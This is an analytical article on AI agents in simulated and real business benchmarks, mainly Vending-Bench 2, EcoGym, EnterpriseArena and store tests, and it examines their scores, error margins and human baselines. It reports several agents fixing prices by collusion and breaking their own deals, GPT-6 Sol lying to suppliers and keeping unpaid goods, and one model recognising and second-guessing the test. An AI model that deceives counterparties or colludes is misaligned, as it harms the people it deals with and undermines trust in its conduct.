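Agents still behaved oddly over long periods after the first Vending-Bench. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, and Anthropic wrote of the "curious ways that it failed". Andon Labs, which worked on the project, later added a second agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper focused on profit. Petersson told Latent Space that the two sometimes exchanged messages all night, and that the messages grew more existential and religious and used more capital letters. They resemble Sonnet's messages about the laws of physics, but they arose from two agents talking to each other rather than from a failed delivery.

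In the simulation itself, the old failure seems to have largely disappeared. Backlund said in the same interview that the early models "crashed out earlier" and that current ones survive the full year all the time. They do so in Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs made harder by adding delayed deliveries and dishonest suppliers. His remark was informal, though, and he gave no count of failed runs. He was also talking about survival, which even an idle agent can achieve. Some newer models still make no profit, and a chart in Petersson's talk leaves them out. Agents still go bankrupt in tests by other groups, including the online-store test by Fan and colleagues.

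The faults Andon Labs now reports are mostly different. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year. The agents coordinated their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, which may be dishonest but requires an agent to keep track of its business.

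Newer agents can also lose money without collapsing. In 2026, Andon Labs put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It ordered too much and was easy to fool. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to get a barista to apply the discount. According to Petersson, it lost about $6,000 in a few months, before fixed costs.

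## Later models and the end of the measured human comparison

By November 2025, nine months after the first Vending-Bench results, even the worst runs of several newer models beat the person's score. Andon Labs then moved to a harder test, Vending-Bench 2, for which it lists no human score. Many accounts use a figure of about $63,000 a year in its place, but that figure is an estimate.

### The first test's last leaderboard

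In the original paper, Backlund and Petersson ranked the models by mean net worth and reported that every model had runs that derailed. Andon Labs ordered the test's final leaderboard, from November 2025, by each model's worst run instead.

Ranking the models by their worst run changed the order of two leading models. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the higher mean, at $4,694.15 against $4,387.93 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro ranked higher because its worst run ended at $3,769.70, compared with $3,333.28 for Grok 4.

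Neither ranking is reliable. The lowest of five results can be at most 1.79 standard deviations below the mean, which happens when the other four are equal. So if each model ran five times, as in the paper, Grok 4's standard deviation must have been at least $761 and Gemini 3 Pro's at least $346. Even with those minimum values, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about $374, which is more than Grok 4's lead of $306. The ranking by worst run is probably even less reliable, because it compares only one run of each model.

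The comparison with the person is much clearer. Six later models ended even their worst runs with more than the person's $844.05, which none of the nine models in the paper did. Grok 4's worst run ended with almost four times that amount.

Part of the gap comes from the models' longer runs, since the person stopped at day 67. At the same daily gain, the person would have had about $2,374 after a full year. The worst runs of Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also ended above that figure, although the person might have earned money faster later, with more to spend on stock.

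Five good runs also don't show that bad ones are rare. A model with a 45% chance of finishing below the person in any one run would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in five runs.

Andon Labs published at least one rerun on the first test. Aigazine reported that the company tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through another firm's servers and then through Moonshot's own. The model earned more on Moonshot's servers, where it finished above the person and became the best open-source model on the test. Servers can run the same model with different settings or errors, which may explain the difference. But Aigazine doesn't give the spread of either set of runs, so the difference could also be due to luck.

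### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs now calls the first test "deprecated". In the new test, a run lasts a simulated year unless the company goes bankrupt, so every surviving agent has the same time to earn money. The starting balance and daily fee are unchanged, but a year of fees comes to $730, which is more than the starting balance, so an agent that skips through the days without selling anything goes bankrupt before the year ends.

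The business is also harder to run. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. Honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can close, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs added these problems after running real vending machines.

Andon Labs, quoted by Futurism in February 2026, said OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did badly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought soda for $2.40 a can and energy drinks for $6, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ordered Red Bull at $1.95 a can in the first test.

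Under the new instructions, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year counts, and "unrealized potential profits" do not. Sonnet's richest run in the first test held most of its wealth in stock, so it would have shown no profit under this rule.

Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders. These should make it easier to keep track of orders. Many failures in the first test began when an agent lost track of one. A run now uses 60 to 100 million tokens, up from about 25 million.

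The 2025 human score can't serve as a baseline for the new test because the length, the suppliers and the scoring all changed. A new baseline would take much more work. The first participant got through 67 days in five hours, so a full year would take about 27 hours at that pace. Five people would need about 136 hours in total, and probably more, because they would also have to deal with refunds and dishonest suppliers.

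### Where the $63,000 comes from

In place of a human score, Andon Labs calculated what a "good" strategy might earn. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the most profitable product that any model found in the first runs of the new test, which was family-size Doritos.
2. Assume that a good player could bargain the supplier down to half price.
3. Assume that a good player could use the first 60 days of sales data to work out the best way to fill the machine.
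4. Calculate the profit from these assumptions, which comes to $206 a day, and count it for 302 days.

The product of the last two numbers is $62,212. With the starting balance of $500 it is $62,712, or roughly $63,000.

This is a reference strategy, not a human baseline. It combines the best product from one set of runs with a discount and a level of planning that Andon Labs assumed. The flat rate of $206 a day doesn't show how much the designers allowed for late deliveries, refunds or a supplier that closes.

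The result depends heavily on the assumed discount. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a bag normally costs $4 wholesale and sells for $8. With half off the wholesale price, the profit is $6 a bag. With a quarter off, the profit falls to $5, and the yearly total drops by a sixth, to about $52,000. With no discount, the total would be about $41,000.

Andon Labs considers half price a conservative assumption because people often talk its real vending machines into giving them things for free. This is weak support, because those people were bargaining with an AI shopkeeper that tends to give in, while the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are supposed to resist and sometimes cheat. The estimate isn't an upper limit, though. Andon Labs points out that an agent could sell more valuable goods or persuade the language models that play the suppliers to charge nothing.

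Like Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* leaves out this background. It calls the estimate a "$63k human baseline" and attributes the gap to the models' lapses in negotiating, checking suppliers and keeping to a strategy. Those may be real weaknesses, but no one has shown that people would avoid them over a simulated year.

Whether a model appears to do well depends on the baseline. The person in the first test gained $5.14 a day, and the reference strategy earns 40 times as much. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, finished the new test with an average of $15,514.70. That is about six and a half times the person's projected $2,374 for a year, but this ratio is only a rough guide because it compares two different tests and relies on one beginner. The model's average is also only about a quarter of the reference strategy's $63,000, though that figure assumes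 a plan that may or may not work.

Andon Labs also fits a straight line to the scores of successive record holders, and the line rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the record would take almost five more years to reach the $63,000 estimate. A line fitted to a year or so of results is a poor basis for such a long forecast, but it gives an idea of how far the record is from the estimate.

### The latest scores

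The table shows selected results from autumn 2026. Most come from the leaderboard as of 23 September and from Andon Labs' post of 24 September, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a 15 November post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). A dash means these sources give no ± figure.

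| Model | Mean money balance | Published ± |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484.21 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,514.70 | $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,936.76 | $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628.48 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619.37 | $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343.21 | $373 |
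| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

The ranking changes quickly. Fable 5.2's score would have put it fourth on 23 September, but by mid-November it was twelfth. If the older scores had not changed, eight more models had scored higher in under eight weeks.

Andon Labs found that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Some of the money came from dishonesty. Andon Labs caught GPT-6 Sol lying to suppliers and keeping goods it had not paid for, but says Astra never lied. In the Arena, a separate version of the test in which agents compete, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games.

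新智元, summarising a post by Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5.2, which ranked low, recognised the test and remembered from the paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and a normal level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs said the model's reluctance to take risks only partly explained its score.

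The person in 2025 knew nothing about the task beforehand, unlike a model that has read the paper. Fable 5.2 seems to have gained little from knowing the sales rules, though that should be an advantage. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the designers do make suppliers cheat and close. 新智元 asks whether such a score measures ability or the model's guesses about the examiner. Andon Labs could test this by disguising the business with a different product and story.

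### What the ± could mean

Andon Labs reports the average result of five runs for each model on the leaderboard but does not define the figure after the ± sign. It could be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% confidence interval around the mean.

How much Astra's five runs varied depends heavily on what the $1,074 figure represents. If it is a standard deviation, a typical run ended about $1,074 from the mean. If it is a standard error, the standard deviation is 2.24 times as large, or $2,402. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about $865.

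The next table gives the 95% confidence interval for each model's long-run mean under the three readings. The calculation uses the usual multiplier for five runs, 2.78 standard errors on each side, and assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

| | ± is a standard deviation | ± is a standard error | ± is half of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,181 to $16,848 | $12,533 to $18,497 | $14,441 to $16,589 |
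| Claude Opus 5 | $8,582 to $13,782 | $5,368 to $16,996 | $9,088 to $13,276 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $6,880 to $7,806 | $6,308 to $8,379 | $6,970 to $7,716 |

Astra's lead over Opus 5 is $4,333. If the ± is a standard deviation, two equally good models would show a gap that large by chance about one time in 160. If it is a standard error, they would show one about one time in nine, and most researchers would not regard the lead as established. Astra is clearly ahead of Terra under all three readings of the ±.

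Smaller gaps are doubtful whatever the ± means. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Astra by $970, which is less than Astra's own ± figure. If Carbon's runs vary as much as Astra's, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in five, even if the ± figures are standard deviations. Opus 5.5 scored $1,947 less than the older Opus 5, a gap that is also within Opus 5's ± figure. Andon Labs presents this as a decline between models, and it may be one, but the published numbers don't rule out chance.

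Both readings of the ± on the September leaderboard are plausible given the results of the first test. The top ten models' median coefficient of variation is about 13% if the ± is a standard deviation and about 30% if it is a standard error. The gaps between mean and worst run in the first test suggest coefficients of roughly 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 25% for Grok 4. Under either reading, the current models varied less from run to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose coefficient was 71% or more.

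The number of runs is also slightly uncertain. In the September post, Andon Labs wrote that the three new models each ran six times, and a chart caption there describes the result for every model shown, including Opus 5 and Astra, as an average of six runs. But in July TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, had already given Opus 5's average as $11,181.87 over five runs, and a sixth run would almost certainly have changed that average. Either the caption applies only to the new models, or the leaderboard label was already out of date in July.

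Running each model 20 times instead of five would halve the standard error. A simulated year costs $104 in fees to the model's provider for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for Astra, so 20 runs would cost about $2,080 for GPT-6 Sol and $16,200 for Astra.

### The two means

Below the leaderboard, Andon Labs has a switch marked "Arithmetic mean" and "Geometric mean" but doesn't explain it. Its position suggests that it changes how the leaderboard combines each model's runs. The chart of balances over time has a separate switch for choosing which models to show.

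When the runs are fairly similar, the two means are close. For five runs that are not too lopsided, the geometric mean is approximately

*M* × (1 − 0.4 × *c*²)

where *M* is the arithmetic mean and *c* is the coefficient of variation. A model whose runs vary by 10% loses 0.4% of its score, while a model whose runs vary by 40% loses about 6.4%. The formula fails when one run ends near zero.

Geometric means could help show whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. Opus 5 has an arithmetic mean $245 higher than Opus 4.7's, but its runs vary more. If the ± is a standard deviation, the geometric means should be about $11,025 for Opus 5 and $10,886 for Opus 4.7, leaving Opus 5 ahead. If it is a standard error, they should be about $10,398 and $10,682, putting Opus 4.7 ahead. Skewed results could shift these estimates by a few hundred dollars, so the test isn't conclusive. Each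 model's five final balances would be enough to determine which measure was used.

### Worst runs and bankruptcies

The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard doesn't list each model's worst run, as the first test's final leaderboard did, but readers can work out a lower limit for it from the means and ± figures. With five runs, the lowest result can't be more than four standard errors below the mean, which is the same limit as the 1.79 standard deviations used above.

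| | Worst run if ± is a standard deviation | Worst run if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $13,593 to $15,034 | $11,219 to $14,441 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,436 to $10,245 | $2,806 to $9,088 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $6,676 to $7,176 | $5,851 to $6,970 |

Under the first reading, Opus 5's worst year still brought in at least two-thirds of its average. Under the second, one year could have ended with a quarter of that average. In that case, Terra's worst run might be better than Opus 5's, even though Terra's average is almost $4,000 lower.

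The same calculation shows that none of the ten leading models on the September leaderboard lost money in any run. Even if the ± is a standard error, none of their runs can have ended below $2,140, the limit for GPT-5.5. If the models actually ran six times, the limit becomes five standard errors, and the lowest possible balance is $712, for Opus 5. Both figures are above the starting balance of $500.

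This supports Backlund's remark that current models survive the full year, at least for the best ones. It is also a change from the original paper, where each of the nine models had a losing run. But it covers only the top ten of 63 models, and five runs per model can't rule out an occasional disaster.

Some models lower on the list still failed badly. Grok 4.3 averaged $35. If it ran six times, its final balances totaled about $210, so no run can have ended with more than that, and each lost at least $290 of the original $500. Most of those runs probably ended in bankruptcy, although an agent could also finish the year with unsold goods and almost no cash. Andon Labs does not say how many runs went bankrupt. Failure is obvious when the average is near zero, but a model that went bankrupt once and did well four times could have a respectable average.

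No other group appears to have rerun the leading models independently. Epoch AI lists the scores on its site but takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard.

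## People and models in EcoGym and EnterpriseArena

Andon Labs lists no human score for Vending-Bench 2, but at least four other groups tested people in simulated businesses in 2026. People lost to a model in one of these tests, won easily in two, and came close to a tie in the fourth. The results depend heavily on who took part, what they knew beforehand and what the designers counted.

### An open version of the vending business

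The test closest to Vending-Bench comes from the Chinese phone maker OPPO. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates three businesses, and its code is public. One of the businesses, Vending, is adapted from Vending-Bench, whose code is closed.

The agent runs a shop for 365 days and can stock more than 600 products. Each day it can take up to four actions: searching for products and their wholesale prices, ordering stock, setting a price or looking one up. It pays for orders immediately, and the simulator rejects any order it can't afford. The goods arrive after a fixed delay and go on sale automatically. A run fails if the agent has no cash and has sold nothing for a set number of days. The score is net worth, which here includes orders paid for but not yet received.

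These rules prevent the mistake that ruined many runs of the first Vending-Bench. The agent can't try to load goods that haven't arrived, because it has no machine to load. It also can't stop the simulated clock by writing text for a thousand messages, because a reply without a command fails the run.

For each group of similar products, the simulator first calculates total demand as

*B* × (*P* / *R*)ᵉ

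*B* is normal demand on that day, which varies with the season, *P* is the average price the agent charges, *R* is the wholesale price and *e* is the elasticity. The simulator then divides this total among the products in stock, giving more to the relatively cheap ones. It adds random noise, rounds to whole units and caps sales at the number on the shelf. A language model generated the hidden numbers before the runs and was told to set *e* at −1 for necessities such as bread, −2 for everyday goods and −3 for treats such as candy.

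Suppose customers would buy 10 units a day of an everyday product at its wholesale price of $1. At $1.50 the shop sells about 4.4 units and makes a profit of $2.22. At $2 it sells 2.5 units and makes $2.50, and at $3 it sells 1.1 units and makes $2.22, so the best price is double the wholesale price. Bread sales, however, are inversely proportional to price, so raising the price leaves revenue unchanged while the shop buys fewer loaves, and profit keeps rising until sales round down to zero. An experienced shopkeeper who kept bread cheap to attract customers would do badly here.

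The table gives the results for all three businesses. In Freelance, the agent solves paid tasks while avoiding exhaustion and burnout. In Operation, it manages an online content platform. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| | Vending (net worth) | Freelance (income) | Operation (daily users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $11,272 ± $1,037 | $2,697 ± $230 | 1,396 ± 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $5,676 ± $634 | $1,816 ± $569 | 1,194 ± 55 |
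| DeepSeek v3.2 | $2,125 ± $411 | $286 ± $494 | 1,210 ± 219 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1,844 ± $329 | $242 ± $374 | 1,595 ± 71 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $1,713 ± $290 | $393 ± $403 | 1,248 ± 43 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1,095 ± $244 | $1,072 ± $188 | 1,192 ± 199 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $1,069 ± $494 | $1,029 ± $55 | 1,081 ± 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1,062 ± $270 | $1,434 ± $166 | 1,096 ± 65 |
| GLM-5 | $933 ± $307 | $1,022 ± $294 | 1,272 ± 196 |
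| Three people | – | – | 1,404 |

Hu and colleagues ran each model five times in Vending and three times in the other two businesses, because their trial runs had varied more in Vending. In the final results, the median coefficient of variation is 19% in Vending, 6% in Operation and 29% in Freelance, so Freelance needed the extra runs at least as much as Vending did. DeepSeek's Freelance results vary so much that, unless incomes can be negative, it must have earned almost nothing in two of its three runs and about $857 in the third.

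Hu and colleagues describe the variance in Vending as similar to that in the original Vending-Bench. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coefficient of variation was at least 71% in the original, while no model exceeds 46% in EcoGym's version. The simpler rules and newer models may each explain part of the difference.

Gemini 3 Pro's lead in Vending can't be due to chance. Its five runs had a standard deviation of $1,037, so the worst must have ended with at least $9,400, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's best run can't have ended above about $2,430. According to Hu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used its daily actions to explore the market, whereas the runner-up, Gemini 3 Flash, often waited.

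The software around the model also had a large effect. When Hu and colleagues added a searchable store of past experiences, Gemini 3 Pro's average in Vending rose from about $11,300 to $18,900. A different memory system raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from about $5,700 to $10,100. With 8 categories of goods instead of 37, Gemini 3 Pro earned more ($14,090) and Gemini 3 Flash earned less ($3,512).

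### The people ran a content platform

Three people took part in EcoGym, but they played only Operation. A run of Vending or Freelance takes 1,500 to 2,000 steps and several hours, and Hu and colleagues found it hard to keep people's attention for that long. There is therefore no human score to compare with Gemini 3 Pro's $11,272. The $844.05 earned by the one human participant in the first Vending-Bench isn't comparable, because the products, run length and customer rules all differ.

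In Operation, the agent takes one action a day for a year. It can attract new users, make the platform more stimulating, pay creators or tighten moderation. Most of these actions have drawbacks. More stimulation keeps users but lowers content quality, and stricter moderation raises quality but discourages creators. If the agent does nothing, creators leave and the number of users gradually falls towards zero.

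Hu and colleagues call the three people experts but don't say in what field. Each had 15 minutes to get to know the simulation and then took about 45 minutes per run, clicking buttons for the same four actions available to the models. Neither they nor the models had any information about the formulas behind the results. The people averaged 1,404 daily users.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 14% more than the people did. The other eight models scored below the people, although Gemini 3 Pro was only eight users behind. Sonnet seems to have beaten Gemini by favouring quantity. It built up 643 pieces of content of middling quality, while Gemini built up 326 better ones. Hu and colleagues don't describe what the people did.

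EcoGym concludes that leading models have the potential for superhuman performance in some long-horizon tasks. One model's lead over three people is weak evidence for this, especially since the paper doesn't report how many runs each person did or how much their results differed. If each person did one run and their scores varied as little as Sonnet's, a gap of 191 users would arise by chance about one time in 30. If their scores varied twice as much, it would arise about one time in eight.

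The people also worked fast, making a year of daily decisions in 45 minutes, or about seven seconds each. The simulation shows the results of every action, but seven seconds is little time to work out the hidden rules that link users, content, quality and creator activity. But they had the practice session, and they could remember the whole run, while the models saw only their last 128 steps. The difference in memory probably had little effect. When Hu and colleagues varied the limit from 32 to 1,024 steps, Gemini 3 Pro did best at 128, and Gemini 3 Flash's results rose and fell without a clear pattern.

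### A lender with one decision a month

In EnterpriseArena, introduced in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the agent is chief financial officer of a consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Interest rates, share prices and other outside conditions follow real data from January 2015 to December 2025, with the dates disguised. These conditions are the same in every run, but the company's own margins and growth vary at random.

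Each month the agent can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the cash balance, reading old records or running a forecast. It must then choose one of three actions.

The agent can close the books, which means staff reconcile all records into up-to-date financial statements. This is the only way to get an accurate picture of profits and debts. The published rules list no charge for it, so closing the books is never worse than waiting in a month when the agent doesn't want to raise money.

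An agent can try to raise money by selling shares or borrowing. The chance of success is a base probability set by market conditions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the company. For shares, the factor falls by a quarter after every successful round, so after three rounds it is 0.42. For loans, the factor starts to fall once debt exceeds half of equity and reaches zero when debt is about 1.17 times equity. A successful request brings in 70 to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. An agent that asks when it has only two months of cash left may go bankrupt before the money arrives.

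The agent can also wait, but here that usually leads to bankruptcy, whereas an idle agent in Vending-Bench loses $2 a day and can last for months. Llama 3.3 70B raised no money in any run and went bankrupt after 38 months on average.

If cash falls below zero in any month, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise, the score is five times the company's revenue in its last year, plus its cash, minus $5,000 for each enquiry.

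### Two finance professionals

Two senior finance professionals provided the human baseline. One has more than eight years of experience at technology, financial and consulting firms, and the other has more than 14, including at Microsoft and GoDaddy. Both kept the company in business to the end of the simulation.

| | Mean score | Standard deviation | Runs that survived | Mean score of surviving runs |
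|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | $152.2m | $29.6m | 100% | $152.2m |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $78.8m | $44.7m | 80% | about $99m |
| GLM-5 | $29.2m | $65.2m | 20% | about $146m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $26.1m | $36.8m | 50% | about $52m |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20.0m | $44.8m | 20% | about $100m |
| Llama 3 8B | $16.1m | $35.9m | 20% | about $81m |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $16.0m | $35.8m | 20% | about $80m |
| Five other models | $0 | $0 | 0% | – |

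The last column is the mean score divided by the survival rate. The five models that never survived are GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small and Mixtral.

Han and colleagues report that 16% of model runs survived. That rate matches eight survivors in 50 runs, five for each of ten models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro left out. Half of Gemini's runs survived, which is impossible with five runs. Its figures fit two runs, one bankrupt and one worth about $52 million. Including those two runs raises the survival rate to 17%. The "Average" row in the published table shows 26% survival and $28.2 million, but it counts the people as if they were another model. The eleven models alone average $16.9 million.

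The caption of that table describes every result as an average of five rounds, but the human figures are consistent with one run per person. The human standard deviations for money raised from shares ($29.5 million) and from loans ($107.4 million) add up exactly to the standard deviation for all money raised. This is normal with two results but would be a strange coincidence with more.

The two people's scores, calculated from their mean and standard deviation, were about $131 million and $173 million. One person raised about $110 million, entirely from shares, while the other raised about $304 million, half of it borrowed.

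These sums are much larger than the lending business. On average, cash contributed $136.7 million to the people's score and revenue about $16 million. Revenue contributed about as much in the surviving runs of Qwen3.5-9B, the best model, so nearly all of the people's lead over those runs came from cash. The score doesn't subtract debt, so borrowed money still in the bank at the end counts in full.

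The people raised so much because they made large requests. Each person made four or five requests on average, and about three succeeded, raising roughly $69 million per success, compared with about $24 million for Qwen3.5-9B. The published formula for the chance of success doesn't include the amount requested, so a large request seems to be as likely to succeed as a small one, though real investors would be harder to convince.

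The people may have known more about the simulator than the models did. Two experts had checked that its financial results made sense over whole runs, and they had the same years of experience as the two people tested (more than eight and more than 14). They were probably the same two people, though Han and colleagues don't say so. Outside conditions are the same in every run, so anyone who had studied a full run could have known when the downturn would come. Han and colleagues credit the people with anticipating it because they built up cash in the first 20 months, well before most of the models failed in months 40 to 60, but professional caution could explain the cash buildup equally well.

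The people used the same enquiries and actions as the models, but through a graphical interface, and they knew that their results would serve as the human baseline. Han and colleagues don't report how long the people took or whether they practised. The people could remember what they had done, whereas the models lost their conversation history every month and kept only a notepad, whose five latest notes appeared automatically.

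Both people survived, but two results are too few to show how reliably people survive. With 95% confidence, they rule out only survival rates below about 16%, which is the reported rate for the models. Comparing people and models directly is more informative. If they were equally likely to survive, both people would do so only about one time in 26. There is no similar evidence that the people survived more reliably than Qwen3.5-9B, which survived in four of five runs, but none of those runs can have scored as high as either person.

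### How bankruptcy decides the average

A bankrupt company scores zero, so each model's mean score is its survival rate multiplied by the mean score of its surviving runs. GLM-5 survived one of its five runs. That run scored about $146 million, more than the lower-scoring person, but the four zeros reduced its mean to $29.2 million. Qwen3.5-9B's surviving runs averaged about a third less than GLM-5's, but it survived four times, so its mean was $78.8 million.

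The rule also causes most of the spread in scores. If one run in five survives, the standard deviation is 2.24 times the mean, whatever that run scores, and all four models with a 20% survival rate show this ratio. Their standard deviations therefore add no information beyond the mean and the survival rate. Qwen3.5-9B's published standard deviation of $44.7 million comes almost entirely from its one bankruptcy, since the scores of its four surviving runs have a standard deviation of only about $9 million.

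The median would be zero for every model with five runs except Qwen3.5-9B, so it would hide GLM-5's one high-scoring run. A bankruptcy in month 130 counts the same as one in month 30, so an agent that manages well for ten years and then goes bankrupt gets no credit for those years.

### Why the small model beat the large one

Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the related Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion. The smaller model's mean score was 4.9 times the larger model's. The smaller model closed the books in 28% of months and asked for money in 13.5%. The larger model made more enquiries per month, but it never closed the books, asked for money in 5% of months and waited in the rest.

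Han and colleagues analysed one of the larger model's failed runs. In the first month, the agent ran a forecast, judged the risk to be low and didn't look at the company's records. It then kept running forecasts that confirmed its plan. From month 18 it assumed that lending would grow by 3%, and it kept assuming this while the actual loans shrank. It asked for money in month 33 with $261,000 left, too late for the money to arrive. In the run they describe for the smaller model, the agent had closed the books and made its first request for money by month 3.

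The smaller model made roughly 16 funding requests per run. Only about a quarter succeeded, but that was enough to bring in about four payments. The larger model made fewer than four requests per run. In this simulation, an agent can survive by requesting funds early and often, even if it doesn't understand the company very well.

GPT-5.4 failed even though it identified the problem in the first month. It wrote that lending was using up cash and that the company might soon have to raise money, then dropped the idea because a forecast looked good. It waited in 99% of months. Near the end of one run, it wrote that cash was healthy at $6.3 million, but that was the previous month's figure. The actual balance was $0.55 million, and the company was bankrupt a month later.

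Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs and the larger Qwen model survived one of five, but so few runs can't establish that the smaller model is better. If both had the same chance of survival, a gap this large would appear about one time in five. The evidence that Qwen3.5-9B outperforms the other models overall is stronger. The other nine models with five runs each survived only four of 45 runs in total. Even after adjusting for the selection of Qwen3.5-9B as the best of ten, chance would produce such a result only about one time in 70.

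### Beginners in an online store

Two later tests with people involve online stores, whereas *RetailBench* compares agents with a program that has privileged information. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), three people without e-commerce experience each ran a store for a simulated year, spread over five calendar days. The store holds no stock and buys each item from a supplier when a customer orders it. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 products at once.

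The people ended with 217,610 yuan on average. The best of 16 combinations of model and agent software, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max with a framework called Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan. Its three runs varied a lot (the coefficient of variation was 55%), but even the best can't have reached half the people's average. Individual human results appear only in charts, so the published numbers don't show how much the three people differed.

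The people earned more than Qwen3.7-Max because they processed more orders, 9,442 against 1,929. They made less on each order, about 23 yuan compared with 29. In the first Vending-Bench, by contrast, the person made more per item and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold more items.

Part of the explanation is that the people took some action in every 12-hour period of the year, while many of the agents slowed down. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods. In another, Qwen3.7-Max treated day 285 as the end of the test and stopped filling empty listings for a while. But effort alone was not enough. With the simpler of the two frameworks, GPT-5.6 Sol was active almost all year and used nearly as many commands as the people, yet it ended with only 40,890 yuan.

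The people were also better at changing what they sold. They followed the seasons and moved to more expensive goods as their cash grew. In June, their average product was in greater demand than 56% of the catalogue, and by December this had risen to over 80%. Shi and colleagues based demand on real orders from the Chinese wholesale site 1688, so everyday knowledge of when people buy fans or hot water bottles would have helped. The models presumably have this knowledge too, but most used it less consistently.

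The people worked through a dashboard and could think about the store between sessions, while the agents had their older history cut or summarised. The agents' software also affected the results. Qwen3.7-Max earned almost three times as much with Hermes, which adds memory and planning tools, as with the simpler framework.

### Experts in shorter tests

The human test with the most participants, *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), had the closest result. It recruited eleven people with reported e-commerce experience to run an online clothing store. There were eleven tasks, such as a trade war or a sudden drop in demand, each run with three seeds for only 30 to 45 simulated days. The people had the same written briefing, tools and limits on actions as the models, and up to 12 hours per task.

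The score runs from 0 to 1, with 70% based on growth in the store's assets, 20% on reliable service and 10% on attendance. The people averaged 0.708 and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged 0.700. Raghuvanshi and colleagues summarise this as people outscoring every model.

| | Overall | Business | Reliability | Runs above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven people | 0.708 | 0.599 | 0.944 | 39% |
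| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.700 | 0.614 | 0.852 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 36% |

The people's lead comes entirely from service. They shipped 96% of orders on time and dealt with 93% of returns, but DeepSeek increased the store's assets slightly more. If the score gave a little less weight to reliability and more to business, DeepSeek would come out ahead. DeepSeek also passed more often, because the people's results ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.16. That spread mixes differences between people with differences between tasks, so it doesn't show how consistent any one person was.

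The people probably also benefited from being allowed a retry. Their average uses one selected result per task and seed, while each model's score averages three attempts without selection. If people always tried twice and the better result counted, a standard deviation of only about 0.015 between attempts would be enough to produce their entire lead of 0.008. Raghuvanshi and colleagues mention the selection and the retry as caveats.

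People did better than every model on four tasks in which the market changed, including one where demand collapsed without warning. They did much worse than the best model on the task with steady conditions, scoring 0.539 against 0.736. People may adapt well to change but find routine work tedious, though with three human results per task this is only suggestive. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also had the models run the store for a full simulated year, but no person did this.

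## How much people differ from one another in business experiments

Backlund and Petersson expected people to vary much less than models, and the person who took their test thought their own risk of bankruptcy was very low.

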